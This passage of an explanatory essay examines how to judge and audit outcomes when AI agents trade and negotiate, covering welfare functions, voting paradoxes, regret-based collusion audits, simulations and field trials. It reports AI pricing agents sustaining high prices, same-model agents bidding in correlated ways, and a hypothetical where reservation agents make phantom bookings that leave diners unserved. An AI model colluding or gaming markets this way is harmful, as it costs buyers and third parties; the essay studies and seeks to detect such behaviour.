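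Other experiments kept the model fixed and changed the wording. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group, and found that adding one sentence could raise their approval from 2.5% to 91%. Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive from their prompts, and agents still helped one another about as often. Agents also kept competing for office when neutral symbols replaced political words such as "leader". But when running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds, and promises of puzzles became more common.

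These results conflict less than they seem to. Rehm's most effective sentences told agents what to value, such as their duty to the community. Zhang and Shang removed a stated goal, but the agents could still see that running out of energy would eliminate them. Each of their comparisons also covers only four worlds, so it could easily miss a moderate effect of wording.

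## What would make an outcome good for society?

Studies of agent populations measure success in different ways, and a group can count as successful even if it expelled some members. To compare outcomes in which some people gain and others lose, an evaluator needs a rule that combines everyone's gains and losses into one ranking of the outcomes. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function.

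### Three formulas and three outcomes

Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the gains of n people. Three common functions are:

- The sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, which utilitarians favour.
- The minimum, W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.
- The product, W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, named after John Nash, who used it in 1950 to describe how two people would settle a bargain.

Suppose Ann and Ben plan to open a bakery together, and their agents negotiate the terms. Ann's agent is strong and Ben's is weak. Cleo lives next door and has no agent. She gains from fresh bread nearby, and gains more if the ovens start late and the street stays quiet. The table shows made-up gains from three possible agreements, compared with having no bakery.

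| Agreement | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 60 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

X has the highest sum, Y the highest product and Z the highest minimum. A unit of gain adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it. Moving from Y to X gives Ann 4 more and reduces Ben's and Cleo's combined gain by 3, so the sum rises. The product depends on proportional changes. The same move raises Ann's gain by two thirds but cuts Ben's by 40% and Cleo's by a third, so the product falls. The minimum depends only on the worst-off person, so an agreement that gave Ann and Ben 100 each and Cleo 3 would still rank below Z.

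Without Cleo, Y has the highest minimum, because the worse-off partner gets 5, compared with 4 in Z and 3 in X. X and Y now tie on the product, at 30. So an evaluator who wants to protect the worst-off person would choose a different agreement depending on whether third parties count.

The sum and the minimum also require everyone's gains to be on a common scale, which the product does not. Suppose we had measured Cleo's gains in units a tenth of the size, so that her numbers were 20, 30 and 40. Z would then have the highest sum and Y the highest minimum, but Y would still have the highest product.

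The product avoids this problem but depends on the starting point. If each person already had 20 before the bakery opened, and we multiplied totals instead of gains, X would come first with 15,180, ahead of Y with 14,950. The product also stops making sense when people lose, as third parties often do, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

### Why no formula settles the matter

Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who developed the idea of a social welfare function in the 1930s and 1940s, held that choosing a particular formula requires a value judgement. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, cite this point and then make such a judgement themselves. They had six agents gather materials for two building projects in a simulated world. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least,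 so at most two of the six survived. The researchers used a language model to search for the rules of behaviour that gave the highest "Societal Stability Score":

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict.

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
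| Best rules from the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The rules from the search rank first under any weights, because they do at least as well as the others on every measure. The order of the other two depends on the weights. If the researchers had given conflict a weight of 0.5 and productivity 0.2, the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules would have ranked narrowly ahead of Claude's.

Kumar and colleagues describe the survival term as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but it is an average. Under the minimum formula, which judges a society by its worst-off member, all three societies would score equally badly, since each lost four agents. Their score also counts only the agents, which had no users.

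An evaluator cannot always avoid such judgements by using majority votes to turn people's own rankings into a ranking for society, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three agents must divide 12 euros and each tries to get as much as possible for its own user. If they vote on pairs of splits, 7, 0 and 5 beats 6, 6 and 0 by two votes to one. By the same margin, 0, 4 and 8 beats 7, 0 and 5, but 6, 6 and 0 beats 0, 4 and 8. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, warns that majority rule tends to be inconsistent in this kind of problem, where people care only about their own shares.

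Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods have defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a method might reasonably have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
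- There is nobody whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, violates the last condition. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With 4 points for first place and 1 for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 points to 9, although no voter has changed which of the two they rank higher. An agent that votes on its user's behalf would therefore have a reason to misreport what the user wants.

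According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker saw the theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible, while Sen concluded that good social choices need more information than people's rankings. The bakery example supports Sen. Ann prefers X to Y to Z, Ben prefers Y to Z to X, and Cleo prefers Z to Y to X, so a majority prefers Y to each alternative. If X gave Ann 1,000 instead of 10, their rankings would stay the same and Y would still win the vote.

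Rankings also leave out who is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking money from Peter, who is rich, to feed Paul, who is hungry. Peter objects and Paul approves. If Peter were hungry and Paul rich, Peter would still object to giving Paul the money and Paul would still approve. A rule based only on their preferences would have to treat the two transfers alike.

Arrow had excluded comparisons between people because he thought adding one person's satisfaction to another's made no sense. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can also compare people with one another. But being able to tell who is worse off is enough, because an evaluator can then rank outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information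 of this kind the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

Two other approaches can avoid the impossibility. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite. The bakery agreements meet this condition, since they run from the most unequal to the most equal, but the 12-euro example does not. Society could also rank options by the median grade people give them. This helps only if everyone means roughly the same thing by "good" or "poor", so it still relies on a comparison between people.

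Sen adds that comparisons need not be exact. Even without a precise scale, we can conclude that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In Lee's pricing experiment, the GPT agents set prices high enough to hurt the sellers as well as the buyers. An evaluator can call that a bad outcome without choosing between the three formulas or weighing buyers against sellers.

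### What should count, and for whom?

All three formulas start from a number for each person, so someone must first decide what the number measures. Sen gives reasons to doubt that it should be satisfaction. Maximising total satisfaction would give less money to a person whose disability made them less able to enjoy it, because others would get more enjoyment from each euro. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may also learn to want little. In a 1944 survey in Bengal, after a famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while widowers often did.

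An agent that learns from its user's past choices could carry the user's low expectations into every negotiation. Suppose a tenant has stopped asking her landlord to treat the damp in her flat because the landlord always refused. Her agent may infer that she doesn't mind the damp and accept a lease that leaves it untreated. She may even be satisfied with the result.

Sen therefore prefers to look at people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. Researchers can observe some of these, such as whether people are undernourished or can read. The tenant's outcome would count as poor because her flat is damp, even though she never complained.

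The objection is that someone has to decide which opportunities matter, and users may disagree. An agent that overrode its user's instructions to serve her "real interests" could also use that justification to serve its developer's interests. An evaluator, however, can use living conditions to judge a whole market without allowing any agent to disobey its user. The tenant's agent could still follow her instructions, while the evaluator records that many tenants end up in damp flats.

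People also disagree about how much total gain to give up for a more equal distribution. Suppose 100 agents share a computing centre that is open for ten hours. Ninety can use any time, and each would value all ten hours at 100. The other ten each need a different hour and value it at 100. If every agent gets six minutes at a time it can use, the ninety gain 1 each and the ten gain 10 each, for a total of 190. If the ten each get their full hour, the total is 1,000, but the other ninety get nothing.

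Tomašev and colleagues call the welfare lost by choosing a fair distribution the "price of fairness". It is 810 here, whereas choosing Z over X in the bakery example loses only 3. Payments could reduce the loss from equal shares. If the ten bought time from the ninety, everyone could end up better off than with equal shares. But the ten must actually pay, because a policy that only makes payment possible leaves the ninety with nothing.

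Some philosophers, such as Robert Nozick, reject ranking outcomes. In their view, a distribution is just if people acquired what they have fairly and exchanged it voluntarily. By that standard, the seller whose weaker agent got less for the broken bike in Anthropic's market has no grounds for complaint, as long as she freely let the agent act for her. One attraction of this view is that it doesn't require anyone to measure welfare. But a chain of voluntary deals between users can still leave people like Cleo, who agreed to none of them, worse off.

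The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took a position in between by combining a market with equal starting budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting his idea to agents. Every user would get the same amount of virtual currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. Users could end up with very different resources because their goals differ, but not because one of them started with a bigger budget.

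Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make up for differences in how capable people's agents are. If Ann's agent times its bids better and wins the same resources as Ben's for half the currency, Ben will envy her leftover budget. They also note that the auction would need extra provisions for people who have no agent or don't want one to take part.

Future people cannot instruct today's agents, yet they may be harmed by the carbon emissions from running them, among other things. Economists often discount future harms. At 3% a year, damage worth 100 euros a century from now counts as about 5 euros today, and at 1% it counts as 37. Later generations may be richer, so a euro may matter less to them, and some of the feared harms may never happen. These are reasons to discount money, but they don't justify caring less about people because they live later, a practice the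 philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

If future people count fully, their interests could dominate any sum because they may vastly outnumber us. People alive now could then have to make very large sacrifices. Judging an outcome only by how the worst-off person fares avoids that, but then even a huge benefit to future people counts for nothing unless it reaches that person. Both results are hard to accept, which is a reason to protect future people through specific limits, such as caps on emissions, rather than through a single overall score.

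### Rights that no total may override

Limits could also protect people alive today. If privacy were only one item in the sum, a large enough profit would justify any intrusion. A right can prevent this by removing options before anyone compares totals. For example, suppose X were possible only if Ben gave up the power to cancel what his agent signs. If people must always be able to overrule their agents, X is ruled out, and Y has the higher sum of the two remaining outcomes.

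Sen proved in 1970 that even a small set of rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. In a version of his example with agents, Ann and Ben have one free licence for an assistant that reads all its user's private messages. Ann would prefer that nobody use it, but would rather use it herself than let Ben, whom she considers gullible. Ben would prefer that Ann use it, because he thinks she needs the help, but would rather use it himself than have nobody use it.

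- Ann has a right to decide about her own messages, so "nobody" ranks above "Ann".
- Ben has the same right, so "Ben" ranks above "nobody".
- Both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so "Ann" ranks above "Ben".

The ranking is a cycle, so any option society chooses must violate either someone's right or a preference that both users share. Two agents looking for a deal that suits both users would settle on Ann using the assistant. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this, because both users would have waived their rights voluntarily. Others reply that some rights, such as the right to vote, should not be for sale. If so, the rules should prevent agents from trading such rights, even when both users would accept the deal.

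The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* connects this result with Arrow's, since both leave out explicit value judgements about how one person's welfare compares with another's. But comparing welfare would not remove the conflict. Even if we found that Ben would gain more from the assistant than Ann would, we would still have to decide whether that gives anyone a say over her messages.

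Absolute limits are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Almost every transaction carries a tiny chance of exposing private data, so a ban on any risk would stop almost all trade. Most defenders of rights therefore allow small risks, and some allow exceptions in a catastrophe. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which brings back some of the weighing that the limit was meant to avoid.

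### Choosing the measure by argument

Philosophers have tried to choose a formula by asking what people would pick if they did not know who they would be. John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that they would pick the highest average. With an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cleo, a person expects 5 from X, 4.7 from Y and 4 from Z, and would pick X. Rawls argued in 1971 that they would protect themselves against the worst position, which favours Z. He applied this to the basic institutions of a society rather than to single deals, and compared resources useful to everyone, such as income and liberties, instead of satisfaction. Harsanyi objected that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

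Which measure is right may depend on what the agents are trading. If people use agents for thousands of small purchases, and everyone wins some and loses some, the differences average out and the sum is a reasonable guide. They do not average out if the same people lose every time, as Anthropic's results suggest users with weaker agents would. When agents negotiate leases or medical bills, one bad result can also be ruinous. In both cases, the product or the minimum is easier to defend.

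### Letting people choose

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to avoid choosing a measure themselves by training an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. In an online game for four people, one player received 10 coins per round and the other three received equal amounts, either 10 coins each or a smaller number from 2 to 8. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

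The table shows how three traditional rules would divide the fund if the rich player gave 5 of 10 coins and the others each gave both of their coins, for a total of 17.6 coins after growth. The last column gives the share of players, across all levels of inequality, who voted for the AI's rule over the traditional one.

| Traditional rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
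|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each traditional rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin given, so contributions fell over time. Paying players in proportion to the coins they gave kept the rich player far ahead. Paying them by the fraction of their own coins they gave helped the poor players, but the rich player in the example gives 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Rich players in such games gave little, which left less for everyone.

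To find a better rule, the researchers recorded how people played and voted. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, then trained the AI to win as many of the networks' simulated votes as possible. They tested the resulting rule on new players, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use for a paid bonus game.

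The AI's rule also mostly paid players by the fraction they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It was not always more popular. When inequality was greatest, 47.4% preferred it to the rule in the last row of the table, which is not significantly different from an even split.

Training the rule on human behaviour made it more popular. Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised only their own earnings. With unequal endowments, that rule paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, so the poorer players lost out too, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The researchers also trained 61 people to divide the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule to these referees.

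Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can vote for rules that harm a minority. They consider this less of a problem in their game, where the poorer players outnumbered the rich one, and suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective. But someone would have to choose those protections, presumably by argument. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop proposals for elected people to decide on.

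The game was also easier to judge than a market of agents, because everyone the rule affected had a vote and had tried both options first. Sen objects to using votes to measure welfare because people who don't vote get no direct weight, yet a judgement about social welfare cannot ignore the less assertive. That objection applies more strongly outside the game. The researchers also made important choices before anyone voted, such as giving each player one vote and including no third parties.

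Later projects gathered people's views in other ways. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups with opposing political views and revises them after criticism. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. Discussion can reveal reasons and strong feelings that a vote doesn't record. But both projects were about what a chatbot or a group should say, and participants weren't asked to judge what happens when thousands of agents trade.

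Any such process also needs a decision about who takes part. A vote can't settle this, because someone would first have to decide who can vote in it. In the bakery example, Y wins if Cleo can vote, but X and Y tie if only Ann and Ben can.

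## Can anyone check whether an outcome is good?

Even if everyone with a say agrees on a measure, such as the smallest gain that any person receives, an evaluator still has to find out what people gained, which can be hard. The evaluator usually also has to estimate what people would have gained if the agents had behaved differently.

### What an evaluator cannot see

In the pricing experiments, researchers could tell when a price was too high because they had written the demand formula and set the costs. An evaluator of a real market doesn't know either one. Suppose two shops sell similar headphones for 60 euros, and what buyers would pay for each shop's pair is spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros. If a pair costs the shops 10 euros, the competitive price is about 48, so buyers are paying too much. If it costs them 30, the competitive price is about 61, so 60 is not too high.

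Users cannot fill this gap because, like the participants in Anthropic's market, they hardly notice when a weak agent gets them a worse deal. A patient whose agent gets 10% off a hospital bill doesn't know whether another agent would have got 30%, and she can't send a second agent to find out once the hospital has closed the case.

Testing agents one at a time misses whatever comes from their interaction. In the naming game, agents showed no preference between two letters until they had met other agents. Interaction can also do harm that doesn't show up in any single agent's record. Suppose two agents bid for an advertising slot and the winner pays its own bid. Each agent's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 90 euros. The seller receives 60 euros on average if the bids are independent, but only 45 if the two agents always bid the same amount. Each agent's own bids look the same in both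 cases. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that bids from agents built on the same model are slightly correlated, which an audit of one agent at a time can miss.

Test results also go out of date easily. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, telling two patient agents to avoid collusion lowered their average price from far above the monopoly level to almost cost. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices. An evaluator who approves a pricing agent in March therefore knows little about it in April if the shop has rewritten the prompt or the developer has replaced the model.

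Even an unchanged agent can perform differently once people use it, because others respond to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. On a Friday evening, restaurants listed as fully booked have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't eat out. Each reservation system might have done very well in a test on last year's bookings, when nobody was yet reacting to it. The "train-test-deploy gap" is the paper's term for the difference between performance on past data and performance after others adapt. Shops and regulators also adapt to new software in ways that a fixed test cannot show.

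### Finding an equilibrium can take too long

Even an evaluator who knows everyone's options and payoffs may be unable to calculate where the agents will end up. In a game with two agents, an equilibrium is easy to calculate once we know the set of options each agent sometimes uses. But if each agent has 50 options, there are about 10³⁰ possible pairs of sets to try. Other methods are usually much faster, but every known method takes impractically long on some large games.

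Theory helps explain this. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-complete", and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that this holds even with only two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In a typical one, a short rule gives the neighbours of each point in a huge network of paths. We know where one path starts, so it must end somewhere, but following it step by step could take longer than the age of the universe. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would solve every problem in the class quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

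The theorem is about the hardest games, so some markets may still be easy to analyse. Computers can quickly solve two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the game with two sellers and two prices took only a few lines to solve. The theorem also leaves open whether agents settle down. But it implies that if no computer can find a market's equilibrium in a reasonable time, we can't count on its agents to find it either.

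Finding one equilibrium may not be enough, because a game can have several. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that it is also hard, in general, to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff. An evaluator faces this problem when trying to work out how far the agents are from the best equilibrium.

Checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. An evaluator who knows what the agents did and what each alternative would have earned only needs to check whether any agent could have done better by choosing differently.

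### Auditing prices by regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. In the game with two sellers, each earns 3 a day when both charge the high price. Either could have earned 5 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of 2 a day. When both charge the low price, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so their regret is zero.

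This calculation ignores how the rival would have reacted the next day. A seller that keeps its price high because it fears a price war therefore has high regret, even if its caution maximises its long-run profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses regret to define competitive behaviour. Under its definition, a seller isn't colluding if its average regret shrinks toward zero as it learns, and high prices that sellers sustain by threats count as collusion.

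They measure regret separately for each price the seller charged:

R = (1/T) × Σₚ max_q Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(p)]

T is the number of rounds, and uₜ(q) is the profit that price q would have earned in round t. The inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged p. For each price p, the auditor checks whether charging one other price in all those rounds would have earned more in total. Hartline and colleagues call this measure calibrated regret, and others call it swap regret.

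Some colluding sellers would pass a simpler test that compares their record with the single best price for all rounds. Suppose a seller can recognise shoppers with little to spend. It charges them 30 euros and everyone else 66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more. But in the rounds when it charged 66, it would have earned more by charging 60, and calibrated regret detects this.

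If every seller's calibrated regret is close to zero, the market is close to a correlated equilibrium, which is broader than a Nash equilibrium because it lets agents respond to shared information. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, as long as none would gain by charging a different price.

The audit has four steps:

1. The seller's software records each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which it chose each possible price.
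2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have sold. This requires the seller to try them occasionally. If it charges a certain price in 2% of rounds, each sale at that price counts 50 times.
3. The auditor calculates the seller's regret for every cost that seems plausible, and uses the cost that makes the seller look best.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is below a set limit.

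*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes an earlier version's requirement that sellers try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, so a seller can't hide regret by never experimenting.

The audit doesn't require access to source code, which is one reason *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) favours making low swap regret a legal requirement. The audit also uses data from the real market, whereas tests before deployment can cover only a few of the situations that a pricing agent will face. Firms can also cheat on the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

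But the audit needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has five possible prices and uses each in at least 2% of rounds, and the auditor tolerates a regret of 5% of the highest price. By Hartline and colleagues' formula, 95% confidence then requires about 360 million rounds. If each visit by a shopper counts as a round, a website with a million visits a day would need about a year. That many rounds is certain to be enough, though fewer might do in practice. Still, the method suits large online marketplaces much better than small local shops.

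A bigger weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two sellers that used a simple form of Q-learning for a million rounds. The sellers' costs were €10 and €20, and buyers would pay at most €100. The sellers mostly ended up charging €60 and €65, although the most profitable equilibrium was €50 and €55. With the correct cost of €10, the first seller's regret was about 1.2 per round. With an assumed cost of €30, it was only about 0.3. If the limit on regret were 0.6, an auditor who knew the cost would fail this seller, and one who considered €30 plausible would pass it. The algorithm had learned from the true cost, but it arrived at a price that would have been competitive for a product that cost more to make.

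An auditor can reduce this problem by examining invoices, or by requiring companies that supply pricing software to record the costs that sellers enter. Costs are easier to check for headphones than for a hotel room, because it is unclear how much of the building's cost belongs to one night.

A seller can also fail the audit through incompetence, like the Gemini agents that stayed at a price of 3.00 and lost most of their buyers. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. It is an advantage for an evaluator who cares about buyers, who pay the same high price whether the seller set it by mistake or on purpose. The audit also covers only what happened, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm will pass if the coin lands on the competitive one.

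Most importantly, low regret shows only that agents are near an equilibrium, which may be bad for society. In the two-road example, the drivers would pass a regret audit at the equilibrium where all 1,000 take the narrow road, but fail it if they split evenly between the roads, which minimises total travel time. The audit works for prices because competition between sellers usually benefits buyers. Before using it elsewhere, an evaluator needs a separate reason to expect competition to be beneficial there.

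### High prices without threats

The audit assumes that sellers who each respond well to the market will not keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tests the limits of this assumption in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer, production costs nothing and buyers pay up to a fixed maximum. Competition should push the price almost to zero.

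Suppose the maximum is 100 euros. The first seller uses a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to have low regret. The second picks a random price between 0 and 100 in each round and ignores the first seller's prices. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale whenever the random price is higher, so it earns p × (100 − p)/100 on average. This is highest at 50, so the algorithm learns to charge 50, which earns the seller 25 per round on average. The second seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 25, and so earns 12.50 per round on average. Buyers pay 37.50 on average.

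The second seller can do better by randomizing its price between about 37 and 100, in proportions that let the first seller earn nearly the same anywhere in that range. A small adjustment then leads the first seller to settle near the top. Each seller earns about 37, and buyers pay about 74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices arise for a wide range of strategies, but the figure of 74 comes from numerical checks with up to 200 price levels.

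The second seller never reacts to anything, and the first only learns which prices earn most, so neither is threatening the other. Neither would gain by switching algorithms, as long as the first seller's algorithm has low calibrated regret. The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the first, but the first would then learn to undercut it.

The first seller would pass a regret audit, even though its buyers pay far more than the competitive price. The second would fail. In the simpler example, it earned 12.50 per round when it could have earned almost 50 by always charging slightly less than its rival. Hartline, Wang and Zhang make this point in reply, and add that prices cannot stay high if both sellers have low calibrated regret. The audit therefore still works, but only if it covers every seller in the market. A regulator who examined only the largest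 firm, or a platform that certified only its own pricing tool, could miss the problem.

The result is more damaging for methods that look for punishment. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes querying copies of sellers' pricing algorithms that have stopped learning, to map which prices follow each pair of prices. In collusive markets, many routes through this map pass through the same few points. In tests on Q-learning sellers, this feature correlated strongly with high profits. But if a seller draws random prices and never reacts, there are no punishments to map.

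It also seems odd to accuse the second seller of collusion. It could say it was offering random discounts, and a regulator would have to penalise it for not undercutting its rival often enough. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of collusion may need to change. An evaluator who wants to know whether buyers are worse off can leave that question to lawyers, because the harm to buyers is the same whether or not it is called collusion.

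### Can a simulation stand in for the market?

A simulation avoids the problem of unknown costs, and researchers can rerun it with one thing changed. But its results matter only if it resembles the real market closely enough. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, list four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society:

- Each agent pursues its own or its user's goals, even when they conflict with those of others.
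- Shared rules determine what agents may do and see, and what happens when they break the rules.
- The agents make their own decisions instead of following a fixed script.
- Many agents interact over a long time.

They argue that no existing system fully has all four. The table gives their assessment of some examples, including AgentSociety (a simulation with 10,000 agents) and Moltbook (a social network for AI agents).

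| System | Main strength | Missing, limited or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Own decisions | Own goals, scale |
| AgentSociety | Scale | Own goals, rules |
| Small simulated markets | Own goals | Own decisions, scale |
| Moltbook | Scale | Own goals, own decisions |

A large population of real agents isn't automatically good evidence. On Moltbook, for example, posts are public but users' instructions to their agents aren't, so an observer can't tell whether an agent chose to write a striking post or a user told it what to write.

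The list helps identify what a simulation leaves out, but a simulation with all four properties could still predict badly. If its buyers never wait for a sale, for example, it may get prices wrong however many agents it contains. But a simple model may be enough for a narrow question. Conventional trading programs follow fixed strategies, so Lee and colleagues would not call them a society, but evaluators still need to model them to understand a flash crash.

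Whether simulated results match real ones matters more, but there is little evidence on this. The higher margins at German petrol stations fit Calvano's simulations, but Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in pricing, and they did not know how the software worked. Simulated bargaining and Anthropic's market with real goods both suggest that stronger models get better deals. These comparisons support the direction of an effect but provide little evidence of its size.

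Koster and colleagues come closer to a proper test, because they designed their rule with simulated players and then checked its popularity with new people. Researchers could test market simulations similarly by fitting a simulation to one city's prices, publishing a prediction of what will happen when shops there adopt a new agent, and then comparing the prediction with the result. A simulation that passed several such tests would deserve more trust than one that only looked realistic.

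### Trials and monitoring

Field trials avoid the question of realism because real people use the agents, but the agents also affect people outside the trial group. Suppose half the buyers in a city get a strong bargaining agent and pay 3 euros less than the other half. They may have received better terms from sellers, or they may have taken the best offers and left worse ones for everyone else. The trial shows the advantage of having the agent when others don't, but not what would happen if everyone had one.

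To find that out, researchers would have to assign agents to whole markets. Suppose ten cities get the agents and ten don't, and prices typically vary by 10% between cities for other reasons. A difference of less than about 9% between the two groups' average prices could easily be due to chance. Comparing each city's prices before and after the trial would make the estimate more precise, but firms might behave well until the researchers leave. Some effects also appear only after competitors have had time to adapt, as in the story of the phantom bookings.

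Monitoring after deployment can continue for as long as the agents are in use and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it finds them only after people have been harmed. The cause can also be hard to identify. If prices rise after shops adopt pricing agents, the cause might be the agents, higher wages or a fashionable product. A gradual launch makes it easier to tell, because cities that get the agents later provide a comparison for those that get them first. If a company launches an agent everywhere on the same day, it can't recover this comparison later.

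These methods work best in sequence. A simulation can rule out agents that do badly even in a simple market, at little cost and without harming anyone. A trial in a few markets can then test whether the remaining agents affect real buyers as predicted, and monitoring can show whether the effect lasts.

### What evaluators can check today

The table gives a rough judgement of how much confidence current methods can support.

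| Question | What an evaluator needs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does one agent get its users better deals than another? | Random assignment in the same market | High for the direction, lower for the size |
| Do certain agents keep prices high in a simulated market? | Many runs and a known competitive price | High for the tested set-up, low for others |
| Did a seller pass up profitable price cuts? | Detailed price records, very many sales and reliable cost data | High with all three, low if costs are uncertain |
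| Have agents raised prices in a real market? | A gradual launch or many similar markets | Moderate at best |
| Is the outcome the best that society could have had? | Everyone's gains in every possible outcome | Very low |

Instead of answering the last question, an evaluator can usually compare the outcome with a specific alternative, such as the same market with fixed prices or with a different agent. In the headphone market, prices might rise by 10 euros after the shops adopt pricing agents, while the shops' costs stay the same and prices stay flat in similar towns without agents. The evaluator would then have good reason to think that the agents are costing buyers money, even if nobody ever learns the exact competitive price.

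## Can better rules lead self-interested agents to better outcomes?

Nobody can retrain every agent in a market, because the agents belong to different users. If an evaluator finds that the agents are harming people, changing the rules may be enough to change what they do. A mediator is a body that changes the rules, payments or information so that self-interested choices lead to a better equilibrium. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design.

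Pigou proposed a toll to solve his two-road problem. Suppose drivers on the narrow road pay a toll worth half an hour of their time. When 500 drivers use that road, the trip takes 30 minutes, so the trip and toll together are as bad as the 60-minute trip on the wide road, and nobody gains by switching. Total travel time falls from 1,000 hours to 750, although the navigation agents are as selfish as before. But each driver is still as badly off as if they had travelled for an hour. The whole gain, worth 250 hours, goes to the toll collector, so drivers benefit only if the collector returns the money or spends it on them.

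### Choosing an agent is already a game

A mediator can act before the agents meet. In their May 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of which agent to deploy as a game between users. In their main example, two users' agents will bargain over a contract. Each user picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second user can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives the first user's payoff, then the second's.

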